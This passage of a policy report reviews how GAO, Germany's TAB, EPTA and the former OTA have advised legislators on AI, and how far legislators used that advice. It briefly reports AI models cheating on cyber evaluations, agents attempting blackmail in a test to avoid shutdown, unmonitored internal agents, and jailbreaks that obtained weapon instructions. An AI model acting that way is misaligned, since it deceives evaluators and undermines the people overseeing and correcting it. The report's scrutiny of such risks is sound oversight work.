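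Former employees may not be free to share what they know. Some told the British committee that contracts and financial interests discouraged people from raising concerns. Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses who give formal evidence to a committee, but it probably would not protect someone who talked informally to a POST adviser. An assessment body might therefore be unable to use the most sensitive evidence until someone has given it at a committee hearing.

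Government secrecy is another obstacle. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. Analysts would need security clearances to see classified test results, and the executive branch runs the background checks. They could put the secret material in a classified annex, but most outside reviewers could not check it. Analysts who handled secrets could also be accused of leaking them, as Ashton Carter was after the missile-defense study.

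### Working from public evidence

A body with none of this access could still learn a lot from published work. AISI has published evaluations of many models and a report on its own failed containment. In July 2026 it also published a study of the Chinese model Kimi K3, conducted jointly with the American center, CAISSI. Members of Congress could therefore read some of CAISSI's work on the British institute's website.

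Open-weight models are another source of evidence, because no developer has to grant access to them. AISI found in July that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An assessment body could hire a contractor to test an open model with AISI's free software and get a rough idea of what the best closed models could do about six months earlier. The gap would also help members estimate how soon a new hacking ability might be available to anyone with enough computing power. But AISI cautions that the gap does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed ones.

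The staff would need to read published scores critically. AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and that giving them more computing power changed how capable they appeared. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test can miss a huge mistake if it checks only whether an AI agent finished the job. When an evaluator publishes a success rate, the staff should ask how many attempts the model had and whether anyone read the records of what it did.

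Assessment bodies could also ask the companies directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their models' capabilities, how they used AI internally, and how they monitored it. Their answers included information missing from their public documents, and METR did not need their approval to publish its report. An assessment body could send every developer the same questions and publish the answers and refusals side by side. A refusal would show legislators where a subpoena or a new law might help, though it would not prove that the company had something to hide.

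## What these bodies have told legislators about advanced AI

GAO's *A Framework to Assess U.S. Competitiveness and Inform Policy Options*, published on May 21, 2026, sets out a method for judging whether the United States develops or uses AI as well as other nations do. GAO did not need confidential information from AI developers because it was comparing countries, not models. Senators Martin Heinrich and Chuck Schumer, both Democrats, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, had asked for the report. GAO searched the literature, interviewed and surveyed experts, and held meetings with 24 people from universities, federal agencies, companies and nonprofits.

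An analyst using the method starts by choosing an outcome that policymakers care about. GAO's worked example is a country's ability to influence global technical standards for AI. The analyst then picks indicators, analyzes the data and writes policy options. GAO divides the indicators into drivers, which cause or enable the outcome, and signals, which show progress toward it. Retraining programs for workers are a driver, for example, and the number of science and engineering graduates is a signal. The distinction helps the analyst write the options, because drivers are what a legislature can try to change.

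GAO explains how such comparisons can mislead. In its example, membership in the International Organization for Standardization is a flawed indicator because only full members vote on proposed standards. A country that spends heavily on research but has few AI researchers can get a high or low overall score, depending on how the analysts combine the indicators. A senator who hears that the United States is winning the AI race should therefore ask how the indicators were combined.

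After 23 months of work, GAO gave the senators a method for assessing AI competitiveness but no ranking. Apart from illustrations, it explained how to write policy options rather than assessing any. The project's entry in EPTA's database, *Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Competitiveness*, had listed 2025 as the end date, which GAO missed. The delay did less harm to a method than it would have done to a ranking, which might have been out of date by publication. Analysts can reapply the method when they have new data, although some of the indicators GAO suggests come from an index published in 2019.

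The request also determined how much the senators would learn about frontier AI. GAO notes that a competitive country needs to consider risks such as job losses and rising energy use. It treats responsible practices largely as a way to earn public trust, which makes people more willing to use AI. It warns that overly prescriptive rules could discourage innovation but says clear ones could encourage investment. This is a reasonable way to think about competitiveness, but it would not help much with a shutdown law. GAO says it examined broad trends, not changes in particular organizations' software or hardware, so its method cannot show whether a new model is dangerous.

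### Misuse and AI agents in two pages

The GAO publications that deal most directly with the risks now before Congress are among its shortest. *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (December 15, 2025) is one of GAO's "spotlights," two-page briefings on new technologies. GAO found that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards, partly because these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Researchers had recently reported getting around a new system's safeguards a day after its release and obtaining instructions for an incendiary weapon. According to an academic study, generative AI could cut the cost of phishing (using fraudulent messages to steal passwords and other information) by more than 95 percent.

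In the spotlight, GAO told Congress that developers' incentives mainly favor better performance over security. It also warned that a generative model paired with an AI agent, a system that makes its own plans and acts on them, could carry out complex and open-ended malicious instructions. GAO stated this plainly and made no recommendation. A member of Congress could read the spotlight in a few minutes.

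Three months earlier, GAO had published a spotlight called *AI Agents* (2025). It explains that an agent can process a customer's return by working with other software, whereas an ordinary chatbot can only answer questions about the order. GAO expected agents to become useful in offices, inventory management and wildfire response. It warned that agents could misinterpret what a user wants or act unethically to reach a goal, and that people might not notice without enough oversight. In one test, agents had tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. GAO also said many existing AI tests were unsuitable for agents because they didn't account for how agents interact with other systems.

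Both spotlights end with three questions and contain no policy options. GAO asked how to evaluate agents' performance before using them, what monitoring could detect unintended consequences, and how agents might affect jobs. In the spotlight on malicious use, it asked how benchmarks or auditing tools could help, what guidelines would work best, and what federal agencies and businesses should do as they build generative AI into their computer systems.

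These were good questions, and less than a year later members of Congress were arguing about some of them in the debate over the FRONTIER Act. But a member who reads that monitoring mechanisms "could be established" still doesn't know what the choices are. Developers could monitor their own agents, hire outside evaluators or report incidents to the government. GAO could have given each option a sentence, including its main drawback, in the space it used to explain how a self-driving car avoids pedestrians.

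At the end of the agents spotlight, GAO offers to brief congressional staff and advise on legislative proposals. A staff member with a draft bill might privately get very useful answers to some of the spotlight's questions this way, but everyone else, including the members who will later vote on the bill, gets only the questions.

### What developers would not tell GAO

GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), published on April 22, is the only one of its AI reports in this group with a full set of policy options. According to Senator Markey's office (2025), Senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters had written nearly two years earlier to request a detailed assessment of generative AI's potential harms and how to mitigate them. Their letter specifically mentioned environmental harms, and in February 2024 Markey introduced a bill to create standards for measuring AI's environmental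 effects.

The main finding was that nobody outside the companies had enough data. Most estimates of energy use covered only the training of models, few covered water, and it was unclear how much of data centers' electricity goes to generative AI. GAO reported that all US data centers together used about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2022, and the International Energy Agency thought this could reach 6 percent in 2026.

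GAO discussed five risks of harm to people, which MeriTalk lists as unsafe systems, cybersecurity concerns, poor data privacy, unintentional bias and a lack of accountability. GAO explained that even the designers of generative AI do not fully understand how their systems produce outputs, so developers and users have a limited ability to anticipate safety problems and can only deal with them as they come up. GAO also said that it could make few definite statements about the risks, because the technology was changing quickly and developers kept some key technical information private.

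GAO offered these options, with opportunities and drawbacks for each:

- **On environmental effects:** keep things as they are, improve data collection and reporting, or encourage more efficient technology.
- **On human effects:** keep things as they are, encourage the use of existing AI risk frameworks, or share best practices and set standards.

It was right to include doing nothing on both lists, and it presented the case for that option fairly. Technical progress might solve some of the environmental problems without extra resources, although current efforts might fall short. The drawbacks it gave for the other options are also realistic. Companies might not want to release data they consider proprietary, and outside reviews that apply the frameworks could be slow, expensive and still insufficient.

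The summary includes no option that would require developers to do anything. GAO suggests that the government encourage companies to share data, but notes that they may refuse. The obvious next option would be to require them to share it, and to explain what that would cost and who would enforce it. To address human effects, the summary offers frameworks, best practices and standards, but no mandatory audits, incident reporting or licensing. Congress was debating mandatory audits and incident reporting just over a year later.

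The senators had asked how to mitigate the harms, so their request does not explain this gap. A more likely explanation is that GAO also writes its options for readers outside Congress. Nearly all of its readers can encourage others to act, but only a legislature can pass a law. A report written for all of them may therefore be weakest on the options that legislators most need to understand.

A body that carefully distinguishes options from recommendations can still be quoted as an advocate. MeriTalk reported even these mild options as GAO's "recommendations for policymakers."

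The same two senators had also asked GAO for a narrower report describing how companies develop generative AI. GAO published it on October 22, 2024, after about four months of work. GAO interviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI, read their published documents, and had outside experts comment on a draft. The companies described similar practices: standard tests, review teams with varied expertise, safety and privacy policies, monitoring after release, and "red teaming," in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

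GAO said it did not evaluate whether any of these practices worked. It could not have judged some of them, because the companies would not describe in detail what data they used or how they selected it. The result is a useful inventory of what eight companies said they did. It contains no policy options because the senators had asked for a description.

Several developers told GAO that they tested their models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for hacking ability, and for "autonomous replication," which generally means a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The frontier AI bills of 2026 address these risks. GAO covered the tests in one sentence, though they deserved more attention. It did not give the results or say what the companies would do if a model failed. If legislators had asked how they would know whether a model had become dangerous,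 GAO might have written a whole report on the subject.

GAO's next report in the series, *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (July 2025), covered the government's own use of the technology. It counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies said that existing federal policies, such as those on data privacy, could hinder their use of it. Officials at four said the technology was changing so fast that it was hard to write rules for it. Congress had again asked for a description. The report is most useful to members who oversee agencies, but it also shows how quickly the government was coming to depend on a few developers' products.

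### Germany's ten-week study and its slow successors

The Bundestag asked about language models earlier than most parliaments. Its Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment commissioned a study from TAB on February 10, 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The committee asked about technical, social and ethical effects, especially in schools, universities and vocational training. The committee published the study on April 21 and questioned experts about it in public on April 26.

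In *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, Albrecht (2023) explained how language models work and what they might do, and assessed their opportunities and risks through concrete uses in business, health care, public communication and law. According to TAB's summary, *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), language models could partly automate writing, translation and programming, extending automation to kinds of work it had hardly touched. They could also make information less trustworthy, reinforce inequality and discrimination, and be deliberately misused.

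TAB meant the study to provide questions for policy and public debate rather than a list of legislative options. Questions were probably all it could responsibly offer after ten weeks, and they were what the committee needed, since it had a hearing in April rather than a vote. TAB could work this fast because it was already monitoring AI in education when ChatGPT appeared.

The monitoring project on AI in education took much longer. It was still under way when TAB (2026) reported on the office's work in 2024 and 2025, and was due to finish in 2026. TAB completed 14 studies in those two years, on subjects that included nuclear fusion, forests, telemedicine and plastic in the sea. Only one was about AI-generated content. It covered deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. TAB examined gaps in the law and what companies, governments and civil society could do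 about deepfakes.

The Bundestag is largely responsible for that record, because its committees and party groups propose the subjects. Their new requests in those years included military uses of quantum technology and the use of AI to run local electricity grids. Both subjects are worthwhile, but studies of them would not help a member decide what to do about an AI model that can break into networks.

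Horizon scanning let TAB raise a subject that nobody had requested. In February 2025, *Large Action Models* (Hille 2025) described a new trend toward AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. The brief concentrated on one design, which combines neural networks with symbolic rules, but the trend mattered more to legislators than the design. A May 2025 brief for the Austrian Parliament also described agents, using everyday examples such as one that could book an entire holiday after checking the user's calendar. TAB has since begun a full project on the potential and risks of agents, which EPTA lists among its members' new work. The scan may have helped to bring about that project, as horizon scanning is meant to do.

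### Nineteen bodies on AI and democracy

Nineteen members and associates of the EPTA network published a joint report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, in October 2024. The Norwegian Board of Technology, which held the network's presidency that year, started and coordinated it. Each contributor provided a chapter, and the places covered include Britain (whose assessment body is POST), France (OPECST), the European Union (STOA) and the Netherlands (the Rathenau Institute). Every chapter covers AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. Three editors in Norway wrote a summary, and the network presented the report in Oslo to representatives of 27 parliaments.

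About half of the world's population was due to vote in 2024, and many people feared that AI would distort the results. EPTA reported that nobody had yet observed a lasting effect or any systematic use of AI to influence elections. There had been individual attempts, such as a fake video the Danish People's Party posted in which the prime minister announced the abolition of Christmas and Easter. But the contributors thought it was too early to conclude that people had exaggerated the danger, since much AI-generated content circulates in private chats where researchers cannot measure it. They also warned that constant talk of disinformation could make people distrust accurate news.

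EPTA's judgment has held up well. The UN's scientific panel still found experts divided on election interference in July 2026, so a more dramatic conclusion in either direction would look worse now.

The comparison of 19 places also showed members of parliament rules and experiments already tried, which a national study would probably have lacked. The Dutch government required public bodies to assess the effects on data protection before using generative AI, and did not in principle allow them to use ChatGPT. In France, a language model summarized amendments to bills and sent them to the right committee, which cut the work from between six and ten hours to 15 minutes. Austria's employment service had released a chatbot that gave young men and women different career advice. According to EPTA, critics also called it deficient and insecure.

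EPTA says the report presents recommendations, although several EPTA members avoid making them at home. Some are easy to accept, such as the Swiss contributors' recommendation that every Swiss organization and public institution have a plan for dealing with harmful deepfakes. Making recommendations in a joint report is also probably less risky than making them at home, because a joint report doesn't advise any one parliament on a bill. OPECST, whose reports are written by legislators, is free to make recommendations and did so in its own AI report in late 2024.

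The report's focus on democracy limited what it could add on frontier AI. The summary acknowledges that researchers struggle to predict what generative AI can do now or will do later. But disinformation, public services and the EU's rules fit that focus naturally, while model theft and AI-designed weapons did not. The gap resulted from the network's own choice, since no parliament had set the topic.

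### The reports side by side

The table lists the newest reports first.

| Report | Who asked | What it offers legislators | Misuse, loss of control and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on competitiveness, May 2026 | Four senators, two from each party | A method for writing policy options | National security is one possible goal of an analysis |
| GAO on malicious use, December 2025 | No requester named | Questions | No system is immune to misuse; agents could carry out malicious instructions |
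| GAO on AI agents, September 2025 | No requester named | Questions | Misuse, attempted blackmail in a test, unsuitable testing methods |
| GAO on federal agencies, July 2025 | Members of Congress | Description | Mentions national security risks |
| GAO on environmental and human effects, April 2025 | Senators Markey and Peters | Policy options, including doing nothing | Unsafe systems, including ones that enable malicious behavior |
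| Hille on large action models, February 2025 | Nobody; part of TAB's horizon scanning | Early notice of a trend | Agents that carry out tasks for users |
| TAB on deepfakes, 2024–2025 | The Bundestag | Possible responses by companies, government and civil society | Harmful deepfakes |
| GAO on training and deployment, October 2024 | Senators Markey and Peters | Description | Ways around safeguards; developers' tests for weapons risks, hacking and autonomous replication |
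| EPTA on democracy, October 2024 | Nobody; EPTA's Norwegian presidency started it | Examples and recommendations | Mainly disinformation |
| TAB on ChatGPT, April 2023 | A Bundestag committee | Questions for debate | Possible misuse |

### Which warnings came in time

The best example of an early warning from these bodies concerns AI agents. TAB began telling German legislators about agents 17 months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and GAO warned Congress about unintended consequences ten months before the disclosure. In March 2026, METR found unmonitored agents inside Anthropic, which confirmed GAO's point about oversight.

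However, GAO's agents spotlight dealt mostly with businesses and public services that install agents to handle orders, enter data or watch for wildfires, while the most serious incidents of 2026 began during tests inside the companies that build the models. The two settings need different solutions. A rule about evaluating agents before a business uses them would not cover developers' tests of unreleased models, and neither would the AI Kill Switch Act.

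The warnings about misuse were also early, and they became more specific over time. TAB named misuse as a risk in April 2023. By October 2024 GAO was reporting that people could get around a model's safeguards with a cleverly written request and no programming skill. In December 2025 it found that no system was immune. That finding gives members a reason not to take much comfort from the fact that the testers in the Zero Energy test, a year later, had switched off the models' safeguards.

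Loss of control got much less space. The agents spotlight gives the blackmail test one sentence. GAO did not explain how the test worked, how often the agents behaved this way, or why some experts might think it is weak evidence about ordinary use. A legislator could have come away alarmed or amused, with no better idea of whether to act. Neither spotlight mentions the possibility that developers would use agents to speed up AI research, which METR found happening at Anthropic about a year later.

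Loss of control is hard to cover in two pages, because the evidence is mostly from laboratories and experts disagree about what it means. That is a reason to write a longer assessment, but none of the requests described here was for one. The senators and the German committee asked how companies build AI, how agencies and schools might use it, how it affects people and the environment, and whether their country is ahead. Most voters and reporters had the same questions in 2023 and 2024. An assessment body that mainly answers requests will tend to be late in covering risks that its requesters haven't thought of.

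Requests from Congress don't fully explain GAO's choice of topics, though. GAO can start an assessment without a request, and it named no requester for its two-page spotlights on agents and misuse. It evidently thought both topics were important enough to cover. It could have followed the spotlights with a full assessment of what Congress might do but chose other work, perhaps because the committees' requests already filled its staff's time.

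### What events have overtaken

Claims about what AI could not do became outdated first. In September 2025, GAO told Congress that agents were limited to specific purposes and that the best one in a study had completed only about 30 percent of software development tasks alone. GAO did not name the agent or the study in the text, so a reader could not tell how old the figure was. Five months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated to have a time horizon of 12 hours. A member of Congress who relied on GAO's description in the spring of 2026 would have badly underestimated what agents could do, although the two figures do not show exactly how much agents improved, because the study and METR used different tasks.

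Some findings became outdated for political reasons. GAO's October 2024 report relied partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to identify the industry's common safety practices. President Trump revoked the order three months after the report. The practices did not end with the order, but any description of what developers do to meet White House expectations needs to be rechecked whenever those expectations change.

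The findings about missing information have held up best. In 2024 and 2025 GAO reported that developers would not disclose details of their training data, energy use and other technical matters. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November 2026 report show that developers still withhold a lot. The explanation that models are "black boxes" has also held up. TAB's forecast that language models would take over part of programming looks cautious today, but it was right about the direction when many people thought of ChatGPT as a way to cheat on essays.

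### Short reports and missing options

In this group, the faster reports generally gave less help with a decision. TAB's ten-week study and GAO's spotlights ended with questions, and GAO's four-month report described industry practice. The report with a proper set of options came nearly two years after the senators' letter. This tradeoff is partly unavoidable, since a team must understand a problem before it can compare ways of dealing with it.

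TAB's deepfake study suggests a compromise between speed and detail. It is one of the compact studies that TAB introduced to respond more flexibly, which are smaller and less detailed than its full projects and which it aims to finish sooner. According to TAB, the deepfake study still examined gaps in the law and possible responses. Its narrow subject helped. A compact study of "the risks of advanced AI" would probably produce another list of questions, but one about incident reporting, or about when a developer should have to tell the government that a model can hack, might analyze a few options well.

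A report also needs to include the options that legislators want to compare. GAO had two years for its assessment of generative AI, but the strongest options in its summary were encouragement and standards. Members of Congress who wanted to compare a voluntary system with a mandatory one would have needed another source.

GAO has another chance with its assessment of AI and cybersecurity, which it began in May 2026 and planned to finish the same year. According to EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity Technology Assessment*, the team is studying how AI has changed what attackers can do, how defenders use it, and what makes it hard to use for defense. Its last question is "What policy options, if any," could help. GAO chose the subject well, but the team began its research before OpenAI's August disclosure about Astra and the Zero Energy results in December. If the options assume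 that attackers can do only what they could in May 2026, members of Congress will have to work out for themselves which ones still make sense.

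## Whether legislators use the advice

Legislators can use an assessment to decide how to vote or how to word a bill. It can also change how they understand a problem, sometimes years before anyone writes a bill, or they can quote it to support a position they already hold. If an assessment body reported that AI developers' own staff use powerful models for months before release, one member might amend a bill to cover unreleased models. Another might stop thinking of AI risk as a product safety problem. A third, who has wanted strict regulation for years, might quote the finding in a speech without changing position.

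These uses are hard to tell apart afterward. Congress declined to require taggants in explosives, but it might have declined even if nobody had read OTA's study. Lawmakers cited an old OTA report after the anthrax attacks, but the citations do not show whether the report changed any votes.

### What users said

The most favorable figures come from a 1990 survey of congressional staff. According to The New Republic, none of the respondents called OTA "not useful" and half called it "very" useful. The magazine does not report who ran the survey, how many people answered or how they were chosen. The survey may have missed staff who never opened an OTA report, since they had little reason to reply. Respondents could also have called OTA useful whether its reports changed a bill or only supplied a good line for a speech.

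The American Enterprise Institute and Brookings found that both parties trusted the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but members can trust a report without reading it. Most of the current congressional staff OTA interviewed for its 1993 review usually had time to read only the summary.

Senator Jim Sasser, whose subcommittee handled OTA's budget, gave a much less flattering account in 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told a hearing that colleagues had accused OTA of producing mediocre studies, most of which ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust." He did not say how many reports had gone unused. Representative Morris Udall testified that OTA had a place in the legislative process, but he chaired OTA's Board. The complaints and the 1990 survey could both be accurate, since OTA had 11 years to improve, or they could reflect the views of different people. Tudor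 and Warner report that OTA did about a quarter of its studies for committees chaired by members of its own Board, so some offices got far more from it than others.

Later evidence is also thin. In Discover's *Congressional Science Analysis*, a blogger described a study for which the Keystone Center, a nonprofit, interviewed 28 people, only eight of them members of Congress. Most of the others worked for science-related committees. Interviewees wanted better guidance on which institutions knew about which subjects, but the blogger doubted that so few people could represent the rest of Congress.

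First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* (2026) explains that congressional staff are discouraged from answering surveys and that researchers have rarely observed them at work in their offices. In fiscal year 2024, CRS sent 75,000 custom responses to congressional offices, and its website had nearly a million hits. These figures don't show what anyone did with the answers.

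The most informative research asked staff how they used analysis, not whether they liked it. *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (Weiss, 1989) reported interviews with committee staff, who knew of a lot of analysis and used it mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. Weiss found little sign that they used it to rethink a problem, but suggested that such rethinking might happen elsewhere and reach Congress through informal channels. If so, staff might not remember where an idea came from, and interviews would miss some of a good report's influence.

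Using analysis for political advantage can still improve a debate. If supporters and opponents of an AI bill both quote the same careful estimate of its cost, they are at least working from the same number. But an assessment body that is quoted often cannot assume it is changing anyone's mind.

In Britain, POST surveyed 157 people for a 2017 study of the role of research in Parliament. First Branch Forecast recommends the study as a model for CRS, though it notes that POST did not track how people spent their time. People may overstate how much research they read, especially to Parliament's own science office. Denmark has more direct evidence of influence, if Sclove is right that its consensus conferences helped to shape laws, though those laws might have passed anyway.

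### Why praise does not show that laws improved

In LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* (2019), Tudor and Warner credited a single OTA study of synthetic fuels with saving the federal government $60 billion in the 1980s, many times what OTA cost. But oil prices fell in the first half of that decade, which also weakened the case for subsidizing oil substitutes. Crediting OTA with the whole sum means assuming that Congress would otherwise have kept paying for increasingly uncompetitive fuel.

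Comparing the laws Congress passed before and after OTA closed would not settle the matter either. In the same period, Congress cut the staff of GAO, CRS and its own committees, and party leaders took over more of the legislative work. If technology laws got worse after 1995, any of these changes could be responsible. Comparing countries is also difficult. Germany kept its assessment body, TAB, but the German government drafts most important bills, so a better AI law there might be due more to civil servants than to TAB. A fair test would need similar legislatures with and without such a body, and a way to judge their laws that did not depend on the judge's politics.

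After Congress lost OTA, it requested more studies from the National Academies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level, according to an analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. Members may not have missed OTA's work very much, or the Academies' consensus reports may have been a poor substitute for it.

### The polygraph study

OTA's 1983 study of polygraphs is easier to trace, because the dates are on record:

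| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1965 and 1976 | The House Government Operations Committee concludes that science does not support the validity of polygraph tests |
| February 3, 1983 | The committee asks OTA to review the evidence |
| March 11, 1983 | President Reagan authorizes agencies to require polygraph tests in leak investigations |
| July 26, 1983 | The committee's chairman, Jack Brooks, obtains an amendment in response to the Pentagon's own polygraph plans |
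| November 1983 | OTA publishes its review |
| 1988 | Congress restricts polygraph testing by private employers |

The Pentagon wanted to give random tests as part of continuing security checks and penalize people who refused. Brooks, a Democrat, and Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican, asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) only whether the tests were scientifically valid. At their request, OTA left out privacy, ethics, constitutional rights, and whether the tests might be useful for other reasons. The narrow scope made the study manageable, and OTA finished it in nine months.

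The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) concluded that no single figure could describe how accurate polygraphs were. It found some evidence that they helped in criminal investigations but little evidence that they worked for screening people under no specific suspicion.

The difference matters because the same machine could be some help in investigating a leak but nearly useless for screening employees. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of guilty people and wrongly accuses 10 percent of innocent ones. If an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 have leaked secrets, it will catch nine leakers and accuse 999 innocent people, so someone who fails has less than a 1 percent chance of being guilty. If investigators instead test ten suspects, one of whom is guilty, a suspect who fails has a 50 percent chance of being guilty.

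OTA's role in Congress's moratorium on the expansion is unclear. The New Republic wrote that the moratorium followed OTA's findings, but OTA published them about four months after the July amendment, which probably imposed the moratorium. If so, the findings cannot have caused it, although knowing that a study was coming may have given members a reason to wait. According to a House committee report, Brooks sought the amendment because the Pentagon's plans ignored the committee's earlier recommendations.

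The study mainly gave Brooks's committee support for a position it already held. But in 1976 the committee had recommended curtailing the government's use of polygraphs altogether, while OTA found some support for using them in criminal investigations.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 is better evidence that OTA's findings influenced what Congress wrote. It generally bars private employers from using polygraphs to screen applicants and workers, but lets them test an employee whom they reasonably suspect of involvement in a specific theft or similar loss. That matches OTA's distinction between screening and investigation, and The New Republic reports that Congress drew on OTA's findings. The match does not prove OTA's influence, because employers who wanted to investigate thefts would have asked for the same exception anyway.

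Other parts of the law have little to do with the evidence. Congress let security firms and drug companies screen some applicants with polygraphs. It also completely exempted government employers, although polygraphs work no better on civil servants than on private employees and the government's own plans had prompted the study.

### Who else explains AI to Congress

An assessment body studying AI would have to compete for members' attention with better-funded sources. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million, according to Transformer. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's final annual budget, which Transformer puts at $45 million in today's money. Meta and Google lobby on much besides AI, so the total overstates spending on AI lobbying. But lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell AI, is growing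 fast, and in the third quarter of 2026 their combined spending was 2.4 times its quarterly average for 2025.

Money matters partly because it lets an organization respond quickly. A Senate aide researching facial recognition told Tudor and Warner that GAO had agreed to study it but would need six to eight months just to staff the project. "So I'm doing my own research for now," the aide said. A company can send someone to brief that aide the same week. The briefing may be accurate and still mislead by leaving out what the company would rather not discuss.

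Think tanks and nonprofits offer training as well as opinions. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff in Congress and the administration. It also cosponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert talks, and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These programs probably help participants ask better questions, but people who learn about AI from the companies may also adopt the companies' view of which questions matter.

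The Horizon Fellowship, like TechCongress, goes further by placing technical experts in Congress itself. The Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government's *Science, Technology, and Congress* (1991) reported that an older fellowship program had placed more than 450 scientists and engineers since 1973, each for a year, and that about a third had stayed on in Congress for a time. In the latest year reported, more than 90 offices wanted a fellow, but only 23 were available. This is good evidence of demand, but outside organizations sponsored the fellows, so the offices might not have been willing to pay for them.

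Weiss found that staff valued information more when they knew and trusted the source and understood the source's political motives, which gives fellows an advantage over an assessment body. A fellow who works nearby can explain an AI evaluation in ten minutes and answer follow-up questions. But fellows work for particular members or committees, and have the same incentive as any other aide to help their boss win. They also leave, and often take what they know with them.

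The Senate tried another approach between September and December 2023, when Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine closed forums on AI. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other technology executives attended the first, along with union leaders and civil society groups. Senators could hear opponents answer each other in person, and people may speak more frankly without cameras. But outsiders could not check the executives' claims, and no neutral staff assessed who was right. The same four senators later asked GAO for its study of AI competitiveness, which took far longer than the forums.

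### Lack of capacity or lack of will

Tudor and Warner argue that another report may not help Congress much if it already hears from all these people. They base this on more than 40 interviews and on figures for Congress's staff and budget. Between 1985 and 2015, staff numbers fell by 29 percent at CRS, 41 percent at GAO and 35 percent on congressional committees. The two science committees lost 42 percent of their staff. From 1976 to 2016, Congress's operating budget grew by 9 percent after inflation, compared with 200 percent for the executive departments other than Defense.

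Congress also came to rely less on committees. The House held about 6,000 hearings a year in the 1970s but 2,000 in 2014. In the Congress of 2013 and 2014, roughly 40 percent of major legislation bypassed committees, and a report sent to a committee is unlikely to improve a bill that the committee never considers.

The remaining staff are short of time and experience. Graves and Kosar (2018) report in *Bring in the Nerds* that about 40 percent were under 24 and half worked outside Washington, mostly on local matters. One aide told Tudor and Warner that trying to learn about an emerging technology on top of the usual work "took too much from me." An aide in that position needs someone to explain which of the existing reports is right and what it means for a draft bill. In 1995, OTA's last director already feared that Congress would have no way to sort through the advice it received (Los Angeles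 Times, 1995).

But some kinds of advice are scarce. The New Republic quotes a member of Congress who complained in a 2019 interview that information free of political leanings "is harder to find than you think." Congress may have too many reports on AI and still lack a trustworthy one on the question before it. More aides would help members compare what companies tell them, but they could not supply facts that no company had disclosed.

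Kevin Kosar, a former CRS analyst, counters that Congress could fix its shortage of capacity if it wanted to, since it sets the size and budgets of its support agencies. He told Transformer that members don't seem to want to expand the agencies, partly because voters assume that Congress already has too many staff.

The votes on reviving OTA mostly support Kosar. Representative Mark Takano offered amendments in 2016 and 2017 to restore its funding, and the House rejected the 2017 one by 45 votes. Most Democrats voted for these proposals and most Republicans voted against them. Takano proposed only $2.5 million initially, so cost alone can hardly explain the result. Graves and Kosar cite an earlier analysis that attributed Republican opposition to cost, pride and concerns about bias. Pride has probably faded, since fewer than a fifth of the members who served in 1995 were still serving by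 2018. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final law included no money for it.

Members have also been unwilling to hear some findings. According to First Branch Forecast, CRS withdrew an analyst's report on tax policy in 2012 after some members disliked its conclusions. CRS later reissued it with the conclusions intact but some of the language softened. According to Kosar, managers for a time told analysts not to end their reports with a section called "conclusion." More money would not help much if analysts were afraid to report their findings.

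A lack of will doesn't fully explain Congress's record since 2019. Washington Monthly reported in 2023 that Congress had steadily increased funding for staff, set a minimum salary and lifted a cap on pay. Congress also created STAA and let it grow. Members seem willing to pay for more expertise at an agency they already use, but less willing to revive an office that one party remembers as biased.

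Both explanations can be true. Members who underfund their staff make it harder for Congress to use advice, and when the budget is tight, few people will support reports that nobody has time to read. Individual members also have little to gain from fixing this. A better-informed Congress would help the whole country, but a member who votes for a larger congressional budget could face an attack ad about it. Members' incentives might change if voters start to blame them for not understanding AI. Members who want independent advice on AI could fund OTA in Congress's next annual spending bill, without waiting for the revival bill of October 2026 to pass.

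## The institutional forms a legislature can choose from

Congress could reopen OTA by funding it, because the 1972 statute is still law. But the office would return with its old rules, under which most members could not request a study. The sponsors of the revival bill also want to change those rules. Other proposals would strengthen GAO's technology team, appoint an adviser to help members find the right expert, or create a body that recommends policies. State legislatures, which have many AI bills of their own, could share a service.

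### A revived office

H.R. 10946, the October 2026 bill to revive OTA, would rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. According to MeriTalk, any member or committee could ask the office for technical help without the Technology Assessment Board's approval, and the office would have to respond within 14 calendar days. The Board would still approve major assessments. The office would also do horizon scanning and publish all its completed assessments.

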